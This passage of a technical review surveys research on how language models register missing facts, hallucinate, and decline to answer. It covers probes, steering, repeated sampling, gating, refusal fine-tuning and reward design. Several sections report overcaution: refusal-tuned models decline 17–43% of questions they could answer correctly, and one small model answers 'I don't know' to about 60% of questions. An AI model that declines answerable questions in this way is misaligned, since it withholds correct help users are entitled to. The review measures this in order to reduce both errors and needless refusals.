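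A model can also reliably detect that a name is unfamiliar and fail to act on it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe could tell invented entities from real ones perfectly, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Steering the model by adding the direction that separated real from invented names made it invent more answers. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the directions for detecting an invented entity and for declining to answer were nearly at right angles, although they found that this angle doesn't reliably predict whether steering will work.

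This result can be right even though it seems to contradict the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues in the same chat model, which can also be right, because the two groups derived their directions using different methods and prompt positions.

Declining isn't always a model's default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events mentioned a year, and the refusals typically began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The set also had 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model declined none of these and got about two thirds of them wrong.

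Kazei found a feature for the opening words of a refusal, but no comparable feature for wrong answers. This suggests that the model answers unless something, usually a recent date, counts against answering. Steering supports the idea that refusal is a separate step from recall. When Kazei steered the model away from declining on 30 questions it had refused, 23 of the replies were wrong, so the refusals had not replaced many correct answers. Steering it toward declining on 30 questions it had got wrong made every reply open like a refusal, but about two thirds went on to give an answer.

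Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it couldn't answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Gemma and Claude as a model that declines by default. Kazei infers this from the refusal rate and didn't trace a default in the model's features, so the refusals could instead come from sensitivity to dates. Kazei suggests that the default depends on training after pretraining, and notes that Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly.

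Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B could both give a wrong birth year for N, but for different reasons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, N's name could suppress a refusal already under way. Qwen3-1.7B would have no refusal to suppress, because a question about a novelist born decades ago contains no recent date to trigger one. Making familiar names less effective at suppressing refusals might therefore help Claude 3.5 Haiku but would probably do nothing for Qwen3-1.7B, which would first have to learn to decline questions about the past.

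## Whether internal signals show that the particular fact is missing

A model that states N's nationality but declines to give N's birth year needs an internal signal that differs between the two questions. The name is equally familiar in both, so all four views depend on a signal about the specific fact.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on 557 facts from Wikidata, many of them the founding years of universities, museums, bridges and sports clubs. Models were much better at naming prominent entities than obscure ones but only slightly better at dating them, so the gap between naming and dating was widest for the best-known entities. Wrong answers reached 37–47% on questions about years and stayed below 1% on capital cities. This fits the exposure explanation, though the paper also notes that almost any four-digit number makes a plausible year.

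Newer models have the same gap. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized 93% of a set of public figures. Of those, it gave the right age for 97% but the right country of residence for only 87%. Asking a model whether it recognizes a name is also unreliable. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14–20% of the invented names.

### Errors that draw on real associations

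A wrong answer can come from something the model has learned about a person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often appear together. (The paper's example of a correct answer based on the same link, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also an error of this kind, since he taught law there but studied elsewhere.) The paper argues that such an error looks much like correct recall inside the model, so internal signals can't easily expose it.

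To test this, they had two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much each model's next-word probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, since the error then depended heavily on who the person was. They called the other errors unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

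They tried to separate each kind of error from correct answers using five signals. They trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. The scores below are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well the errors are separated from correct answers. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
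|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Internal state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A detector that scores 0.69 isn't much use in practice. At a moderate threshold, the best detector for LLaMA caught 60% of the associated errors but also flagged 32% of the correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and flagged about 8% of the correct answers.

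Associated errors are mainly a problem with well-known people. When LLaMA was asked about the most popular of three groups of people, 52% of its answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. For the least popular group, associated errors made up 1% of answers. If the detector's rates held for the most popular group, then in every 1,000 answers it would catch 84 of the 140 associated errors and wrongly flag 167 of the 520 correct answers. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may be a substantial part of what people see in everyday use. That seems right, although unassociated errors were more than twice as common even in the most popular group.

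If the guess of 1963 for N were wrong, it would probably count as an associated error, because nothing would lead the model to favor that year without the name. It would be an atypical one, though, since associated errors usually came with concentrated probabilities and the model spreads its guesses about N over a decade.

The way Cheang and colleagues labeled errors partly determined their result. They classed errors as associated if they depended on the name at least as much as correct answers do, so a detector that measures attention to the name was bound to do badly on them, as they acknowledge. But the labels didn't guarantee that disrupting the model's internal state directly, at the name and at the end of the prompt, would affect associated errors about as strongly as correct answers, which it did. The labels also don't explain why the best detector reached only 0.69, since a separate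 internal record of whether the answer was true, if LLaMA had one, could still have distinguished these errors from correct answers. Even so, the gap between 0.69 and 0.93 comes from splitting a continuous range of errors in two. With both kinds mixed together, detection on LLaMA scored about 0.8.

### Training a model to decline such errors

If a model's internal state is nearly the same when it makes an associated error as when it answers correctly, training it to decline in one case should affect the other. Cheang and colleagues tested this with refusal tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with refusals. In one run, they trained LLaMA on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, paired with refusals, and 1,000 that it had answered correctly, paired with its original answers. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type.

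After the training, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% (56 of 200) of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% (59 of 200) of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training hadn't taught it to tell associated errors from correct answers.

In a second run, Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions that had led to associated errors instead. It then declined 33% of new questions of that type, only five points more than in the first run, and 23.5% of the questions behind unassociated errors. They attribute this to the model's internal states, which are similar across unassociated errors, so the model can learn one pattern that covers them. The states behind each associated error carry traces of that question's subject.

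This training was light, just a single pass through 2,000 examples, and a better method might do more. But if N's birth year behaved like a typical associated error, a model trained in the first way would still guess the year about seven times in ten, and would refuse to give N's nationality about three times in ten.

### Familiarity that most models don't act on

A model may also have a usable signal and ignore it. After finding that Bielik models separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, Brzezinka ran a larger study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, with 1,440 Polish names. The names of real athletes, cities, writers and musicians made up 1,200 of these, spread evenly from the least viewed Wikipedia pages to the most viewed, and the other 240 were invented. The twelve models came from the Bielik and PLLuM families, which were trained heavily on Polish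 text, and from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Brzezinka asked each model who or what each entity was and read its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer.

Probes separated real names from invented ones in every model family. For the largest model in each family, they scored between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a classifier that used only the name's spelling. In the Polish-trained models, the signal also rose with popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, so familiarity seems to come in degrees and to depend on exposure.

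Brzezinka then checked how often the largest model of each family declined to answer, using 1,600 answers from each. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never did, even when the entity didn't exist. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52% of answers about musicians, 58% about athletes and 64% about writers, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies on top of any signal of familiarity. Gemma's low rate for cities wasn't due to accurate recall. It was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 real entities it gave answers about, so even if all 13 were cities, it would have been wrong about most of the 60 cities in the test.

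In a further experiment, Brzezinka showed that familiarity can control Gemma-4-12B's refusals. Without steering, the model declined to describe 24% of 42 famous athletes, 81% of 42 obscure ones and 64% of 42 invented ones. Steering it toward "unfamiliar" made it decline all the famous athletes. When steered toward "familiar", it declined none of the obscure or invented ones and wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Steering in random directions at the same strength never produced a refusal and often garbled the text. As with the earlier steering experiments on Gemma 2, this doesn't prove that the model normally decides this way, because Brzezinka steered at every position in the text and derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test.

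Brzezinka notes a more basic limit. The probe learned only to separate real names from invented ones, and a model can register that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it. Detecting missing facts proved much harder in the earlier Bielik study, where Brzezinka tried to use a probe to sort its 42 famous athletes into those the model described correctly and those about whom it invented details. In the eight comparisons with enough athletes in both groups, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and three were no better than a probe could achieve on shuffled labels. With so few athletes, the study could easily have missed a useful signal, but it found nothing close to the near-perfect familiarity signal.

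### Answering first and doubting later

Some models detect that they should decline, but too late or too weakly to do so. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed several documents, one of which was missing.

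Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues defined

margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts a refusal.

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so it carried some information about whether a question could be answered. Averaged across the models, however, it was still positive for 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

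Every attention head and MLP contributes to the margin. To find the ones that matter, the researchers gave each component a scaling factor that could reduce its output, and adjusted all the factors together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to push every factor up, and separately to push every factor down. The components whose factors resisted this pressure made up a small circuit, typically about 5% of the total.

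Within this circuit, the components that favor answering tend to come before those that favor declining. By 60–70% of the way through the layers, more than twice as many answering components as declining components had appeared. Even when a model ended up declining, its margin rose until about 80% of the way through, then fell sharply. On one unanswerable question, late components in Qwen 3.5 4B lowered the margin only to +3.25, so the model answered.

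Strengthening the components that favor declining reduces one kind of error but increases another. When the researchers amplified them up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models were set to answer fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions they were set to decline rose from 32% to 42%. A small network that read each component's contribution separately raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. A network that read the same number of components from outside the circuit did clearly worse. So the separate contributions contain information about whether to answer that is partly lost when the model adds them up. The method also improved decisions by about six points on two new question sets in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

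None of these benchmarks tests partial knowledge. The question of N's birth year has an answer, and nothing in its wording suggests that the model lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so it isn't known whether a late push toward declining occurs in those cases.

### One name, two questions

These experiments point to two failures. The models that Brzezinka and Nguyen and colleagues studied often answered despite having a signal that should have made them decline. A developer could fix that by training the model to respond to the signal, or by reading the signal with separate software. The failure that Cheang and colleagues found is harder to fix. The signal was weak because the model produced wrong answers in much the same way as right ones.

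A model that lacks N's birth year might guess it from a vague sense of N's period, and its internal state may then differ enough from ordinary recall for a probe to detect. But if N's best-known novel is set in 1963 and the model has come to link that year with N, it may guess 1963. That guess rests on a real association, so a probe may well fail to detect that the model lacks the birth year.

As with hedging, the most direct test would keep the name fixed and change the fact, but none of the three studies reports such a test. Cheang and colleagues come closest, because their questions cover four facts about people. But they pool the results, so a probe can score well just by separating famous people from obscure ones. To rule this out, researchers would need to score the probe separately for each name. It would also be worth repeating the study on newer models, since it used models with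 only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of the shared name because it compares the model's answers to each question. If the model answered each question about N five times, all five answers would give the same birth year about 0.3% of the time and the same nationality about 86% of the time. Researchers often group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread over the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, is higher when the model's answers vary more in meaning.

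In Brzezinka's first study, semantic entropy over five answers predicted errors with scores of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger Bielik models. However, the test included obscure and invented athletes, about whom nearly every answer would be wrong. Comparing repeated answers works less well for associated errors. When Cheang and colleagues drew five answers per question from LLaMA, consistency separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.84, but separated associated errors from correct answers with a score of only 0.62.

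A model can repeat the same mistake. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of its hallucinations on one reading test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer all ten times. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models also make confident errors about facts they can otherwise recall. In one setting with a Mistral model, about a fifth of hallucinations about such facts exceeded the paper's certainty threshold. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

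Some evidence suggests that a model's internals can still reveal an error it repeats. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, kept only questions that a model answered the same way five times, whether rightly or wrongly. Semantic entropy scored just 0.58 to 0.71 on these questions. They then added a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measured how this changed the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to shift to make the answer more likely. The change in the gradient scored 0.70 to 0.78. The idea is that a fact learned from many sources withstands the noise better than a memorized mistake.

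This is some evidence against Cheang and colleagues' pessimistic view, but the improvement was small on some tests, and the models (Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 and 8 billion parameters) are old. Liew and colleagues also warn that the method may flag true but rare facts, because a model memorizes those in much the same way. For a moderately known novelist, it could flag facts the model has learned.

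### Reading the signal after the model has reasoned

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can apply a probe after the model has tried to recall the fact. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, applying the probe between the reasoning and the answer. They trained it on 10,000 trivia questions and tested it on four question sets, comparing its estimates with the model's stated confidence.

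On EntityQuestions, which asks for facts about named entities, Qwen3-14B was right only 27% of the time. Its stated confidence was off by 53 percentage points on average, almost always too high, while the probe was off by about one point. The probe was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model got just 7% right, its stated confidence was off by 66 points and the probe by 8. The probe can still be badly wrong on a single question. When asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B answered "York" instead of Glasgow with a stated confidence of 85, and the probe still gave that answer a 66% chance of being right.

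The probe was much worse at choosing between different answers to the same question, with scores of about 0.65 and 0.64 in the two models. Xi and colleagues conclude that it mainly identifies which questions the model can answer. For N, that is the more important ability, because the model can decline without working out whether 1962 or 1963 is correct. It only has to recognize that it doesn't know the year. These results are therefore the most encouraging so far, but they have the same gap as the others, because EntityQuestions covers many different entities and some of the probe's success may come from recognizing which ones the model knows well.

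Xi and colleagues also trained models to state the probe's estimate. They replaced the confidence figures in the models' reasoning with the probe's estimates, then trained the models on the edited text. Qwen3-14B's average error in confidence fell from 54 points to 11 on question sets it hadn't trained on. Stating the estimate matters because users of a commercial chatbot can't read its activations.

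For the largest reasoning models, outside researchers mostly have to rely on what the models write. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes tests on eight model setups, four of them reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 preview and Kimi K2 Think. The models stated their confidence in an answer without knowing that they could later abstain. Their stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they would stick with the answer than of whether it was right. A confident reply of "1963" may therefore mean only that the model is ready to commit to it.

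### Probes as gates before answering

A probe can also trigger a search or an "I don't know" before the model starts to answer. This takes very little extra compute, because the model has to process the question anyway. Repeated sampling requires several full answers and a way to group them, so it can only trigger these responses afterward.

In the larger study, Brzezinka tested how well each method predicted whether most of a model's five answers about a real entity would be wrong. The gate scored 0.76 for Bielik, 0.72 for PLLuM and 0.91 for Qwen3, while semantic entropy scored 0.81, 0.78 and 0.81. These differences don't mean much because the models got so little right. Qwen3, for example, was mostly correct on only seven of 240 entities. Gemma's scores are even harder to interpret because the grader usually marked its refusals as correct.

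A gate should let through the better answers, so Brzezinka ranked the questions by each signal, let through a growing share of them and averaged the error rates. Over all four models, the average error rate was 80% with the gate and 71% with semantic entropy, but nearly all of that difference comes from Gemma. For the other three, the averages work out at 83% and 82%, compared with 91% if the models answered everything. On those three, the gate worked about as well as semantic entropy and took less compute, because semantic entropy needs five samples. Neither signal made the models reliable on obscure Polish names.

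All of Brzezinka's questions asked who or what something was. A gate trained on them can't learn that a model may have one fact about a person but lack another, so it would probably treat N's nationality and birth year alike. A better training set would include several facts for each name, each labeled by whether the model gets it right.

A gate that acts before the model reasons may also block facts that the model could have recalled by reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The probe that Xi and colleagues used avoids this problem because it runs after the model has reasoned, but the operator then has to run the reasoning on every question. A sensible compromise would be to use the early gate only to catch unfamiliar names. The question about the made-up author's birth year would then go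 straight to a search, while the question about N's birth year would pass the gate and need a second check after the model had reasoned.

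## Teaching the limits of knowledge with training examples

A developer can fine-tune a model (train it a little further) to check for itself whether it has the facts to answer, instead of leaving it unchanged and adding a probe or gate to do the check. The training examples pair questions with the replies the model should give. Models learn different facts, so the developer has to find out which ones this model has learned before writing the replies.

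### Making the examples

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. The developer collects questions with known answers and runs a forced attempt, in which the model answers each question several times and may not decline.
2. A program or another model grades every answer.
3. If the share of right answers reaches a chosen cut-off, the question gets the label "held". Otherwise it gets the label "not held".
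4. The developer writes a target reply for each question, such as the answer itself for a held fact and "I don't know" for a missing one.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the questions and target replies.

Suppose N was born in 1963 and the model answers three questions about N ten times each. It gets the nationality right ten times, the decade of birth eight times and the exact year three times. The target replies depend on the cut-off.

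| Right answers needed | Nationality (10 of 10) | Decade (8 of 10) | Exact year (3 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| 8 | The answer | The answer | "I don't know" |
| 3 | The answer | The answer | The answer |

The cut-off is a confidence threshold applied during training instead of when the model answers. At a cut-off of three in ten, the training target for the birth year is an unhedged "1963". This teaches the model to state as fact a guess that it gets wrong seven times in ten.

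Ten answers also measure knowledge only roughly. If the model gives N's nationality correctly 97% of the time, it will get at least one of ten answers wrong about 26% of the time, and a cut-off of ten will then label the nationality "not held". Lowering the cut-off to nine reduces that risk to about 3%, but a cut-off of five would label the birth year "held" by luck about 15% of the time.

### Three recipes

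In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the simplest kind of label, based on one model answer per question. In the main version, they kept the correct answer as the target and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a variant, they replaced the target answer to each missed question with one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown".

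The drawback is easier to see with the variant. The researchers trained LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on 5,575 factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. On new questions about the same topics, it answered 44% and got 87% of those right. A model fine-tuned as usual, on the correct answer to every question, answered all of them and got 67% right. So out of every 100 questions, the variant cut wrong answers from 33 to 6, but it also cut right ones from 67 to 38. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the two models score about the same. On topics outside the training set, the variant does much better, scoring 16 against −16.

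Zhang and colleagues also tested the original model on the questions that the variant chose to answer. Their figures imply that the variant declined about 17% of the questions that the original had got right, and that this share rose to about 40% on topics outside the training set. The variant could also mislead by saying that a fact was unknowable when the model only lacked it. Asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that this was impossible to know, although the answer is Paris.

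Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured knowledge more carefully. They had Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat answer each of 87,622 TriviaQA questions ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. In the training examples, the answer to a known question was one of the model's own correct answers, so the examples taught it no new facts. The answer to every other question was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

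By this standard, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known to the original model. The fine-tuned model declined 84% of the unknown questions, and only 6% of its replies were wrong answers, but it also declined 43% of the known questions. A 70-billion-parameter version needlessly declined 11% of all questions, compared with 19% for the small one. Training the small model on a better and a worse reply to each question, a method called direct preference optimization, raised right answers from 29% to 39% of all questions but lowered correct refusals from 46% to 39%.

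Cheng and colleagues found that raising the cut-off increased the model's truthfulness, which they define as the combined share of right answers and correct refusals. This measure favors high cut-offs because raising the cut-off also labels more test questions as unknown, and declining those counts as a success. At the highest cut-off, a model that declined every question would score 55%. A more useful experiment combined the examples from all ten cut-offs and added a line to each question stating how readily the model should answer. An operator can then change the policy without retraining the model.

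*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure that Meta used for Llama 3. The model generated a question about a passage from its pretraining text, answered it several times without the passage, and graded the answers against the passage for correctness and informativeness. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generated a refusal to use as the training target. These questions suit partial knowledge well because every entity in them appeared in the model's pretraining text. But Meta's description gives no figures for the errors the procedure removed or the needless refusals it caused.

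The three recipes would treat N's birth year differently.

| Recipe | Answers per question | Target for a missing fact | Training on N's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, main version | 1 | The correct answer and "I am unsure" | "1963", with a 30% chance of "I am sure" and a 70% chance of "I am unsure" |
| "I don't know" datasets | 10 | A fixed refusal | A refusal, unless the developer sets the cut-off at three or lower |
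| Llama 3 | Several | A refusal written by Llama 3 | Probably no refusal, because some of the answers are right |

The R-Tuning entry assumes that the model picks its one answer at random according to its probabilities. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would answer 1963, which is correct in this example, so the label would always be "I am sure". Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this problem by having the model answer each question ten times and adding "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. This version ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original in eight of twelve comparisons. However, it labels half of the questions as unsure regardless of how many the model can answer correctly.

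### Why teaching missing facts can teach guessing

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that teaching a model facts it lacks, by including examples such as "N was born in 1963", can damage its answers about other things.

They sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, knew the answers. They asked the model each question using ten different prompts, and took its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets from each group. The table shows the percentage of test questions each copy got right at its best point in training and after 50 passes through the examples. The last column covers only questions the original model had got right in all ten prompts.

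| How the original model did on the training questions | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through the training data, the copy of the model trained only on facts it lacked got nearly half of the questions whose answers it had known best wrong. Training had probably taught it to give specific answers that nothing in its weights supported. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the loss in accuracy came late in training.

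For mixtures of known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, it fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training set, so examples about where places are located could cause errors about who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the words in those answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which may help explain these errors.

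Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. With half of the examples relabeled, the model answered 59% of the test questions at its best point and got 62% of those right. Per hundred questions, it gave 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for the model trained on the correct answers. After 50 passes through the examples, it answered slightly fewer questions with the same accuracy. R-Tuning's main version lacks this protection because it trains the model on correct answers the model doesn't know, with "I am unsure" added. The risk was probably small, since the researchers made only one pass through the examples.

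The table also shows a risk of strict cut-offs. The best training set consisted of facts that the model sometimes got right, and training on them made the model better at recalling other half-known facts. A cut-off of ten out of ten attaches "I don't know" to many questions about such facts. If N's birth year is one of them, the developer might do better to train the model to recall it. But Gekhman and colleagues grouped questions mainly by whether the model's most likely answer was right, not by how sure the model was. If N was born in 1963 and that was the model's top answer to every prompt, the question would fall in the best-known group even if the model gave that year a probability of only 30%.

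### The default for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general account of what such training does. When a training question is unfamiliar, the model has little to connect it to the right answer. It can still reduce its training loss by learning the mix of target replies given to unfamiliar questions, which is its best guess when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues propose that the model falls back on this mix when it meets a new question it can't answer. If the target was "I don't know" for 80% of the unfamiliar examples and a specific answer for the other 20%, the model would decline about 80% of such new questions and invent answers to the rest.

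In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the right answers to familiar questions were split evenly among all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's choices approached an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

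They also trained three models on TriviaQA. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more of them instead. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but to randomly chosen questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So training on enough refusals doesn't teach a model when to decline unless the refusals are matched to unfamiliar questions.

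Too many refusals in the training examples can still do harm. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning's labels to Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model that got about half of its questions wrong. After this training, about 60% of its answers were "I don't know", and later reinforcement learning didn't fix the problem. On mathematics problems, the final model did worse than one trained with "I don't know" on a random 30% of questions. On medical questions, the results were mixed, and the test had only about 100 questions. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting refusals to 20–30% of the examples. Kang's result implies that a developer should reach that limit by leaving out some of the missed questions, rather than by assigning refusals at random.

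### When the model learns to judge by the name

A training set can have correct labels and still teach a model the wrong rule. Suppose it contains 500 questions about very famous people, all with answers, and 500 about very obscure people, all with "I don't know". The developer wants the model to decline when it lacks the fact. But declining whenever the name is unfamiliar fits all 1,000 examples equally well, and familiarity is an easy signal for a model to use. If a model that learned this rule recognized a person but knew only their nationality, it would give a birth year just as readily.

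Real training sets are less extreme, but they still lean this way. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered only 5% of questions about the least popular group of people, against 52% for the most popular. Declining would therefore be the correct response to 95% of questions about the least popular group, so examples about obscure people could teach the model almost nothing beyond declining when it sees an obscure name. Always answering questions about the most popular group would be correct only 52% of the time, so the model could learn a better rule from the questions about well-known people that it gets wrong.

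The published results are consistent with models judging by whether a name is familiar. The model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned declined 98% of questions about invented entities, but it was much less accurate on real trivia, where it declined 84% of the questions it didn't know and 43% of those it did. R-Tuning models also declined nearly all questions about invented things. We can learn little about N from results on invented entities, because a model can do very well just by noticing that their names are unfamiliar.

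As with training a gate, the remedy is to include several facts about each person and label each one separately. A rule based only on the name would then fail on either N's nationality or N's birth year. The set must also vary which facts are missing, for example by including another novelist, M, whose birth year the model has learned but whose nationality it hasn't. Otherwise, the model might learn to decline questions about dates.

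| | Nationality | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| N | The answer | "I don't know" |
| M | "I don't know" | The answer |

Neither the name nor the type of question now predicts the right reply. A model could still memorize the four replies, so the developer would have to test it on people who weren't in the training set. The method also requires the model to have an internal signal that the particular fact is missing. That signal may be weak for errors based on real associations, as Cheang and colleagues found when they tried to train a model to decline questions that lead to such errors.

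Ellinger and Groh's training data on partial answers come close to this design, because the level of detail is set separately for each question about a person. The answers about one person could include an exact date of birth but only the country of death. But their main score combines results for different people, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes facts it has learned about a person from facts it lacks about the same person. The confidence training by Xi and colleagues has the same limitation.

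Other recent datasets deal with different kinds of missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses 4,600 examples in which the model must decline and then either ask a useful question or identify the key information that is missing. Such a reply is better than a bare "I don't know", but nobody could reliably answer these questions from the information given. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the same questions in both training conditions, so their wording can't explain a difference in results. A similar control would be useful for names, but this paper's labels depend on whether a supplied passage supports an answer, not on what the model remembers.

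There is therefore good evidence that training examples can reduce wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without causing needless refusals. To show both for N, a study would have to test the model on names not used in training and find fewer invented birth years and at least as many correct nationalities.

### Labels go out of date

A label records what one model could recall when the developer tested it. If a later version learns N's birth year, the old example will train it to withhold that year. A smaller version may no longer be able to recall N's nationality, in which case the old example will train it to state a fact it hasn't learned, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful.

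Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of using other models' labels by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral and Baichuan, both of which had more questions labeled "I don't know". With its own labels, Llama needlessly declined 19% of all test questions. With Mistral's labels it declined 28%, and with Baichuan's 36%. Right answers fell from 29% with its own labels to 18% with Mistral's and 9% with Baichuan's. A new version of the same model would probably differ less from the old one than these models did from each other, so the old version's labels should do less damage.

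Labels can also be wrong if the developer tests the model without letting it reason but users get a version that reasons first, because that version will be able to recall many of the facts labeled "not held." The developer should therefore run the forced attempts under the conditions in which the model will be used, and repeat them for each new version. The developer can reuse the questions and correct answers, but ten attempts at each TriviaQA question still require about 876,000 new answers per version. Gekhman and colleagues' more detailed labels took 170 answers per question, or more than 15 million in all.

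## What different rewards teach a model to do

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because a grader marks the answers the model gives during training, rather than ones it gave beforehand. The developer decides how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention earn, and doesn't have to attach "I don't know" to particular questions. Depending on those points, the model can learn to guess every birth year or to withhold even N's nationality.

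### Comparing each answer with its group

Most recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model generates a group of answers, often eight, and a grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An answer with a poor reward can therefore become more likely if the other answers in its group received lower rewards.

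Suppose N was born in 1963, and the model is asked for N's birth year eight times. It answers correctly twice, gives a wrong year five times and declines to answer once. The table compares two ways of scoring these responses, before dividing by the standard deviation.

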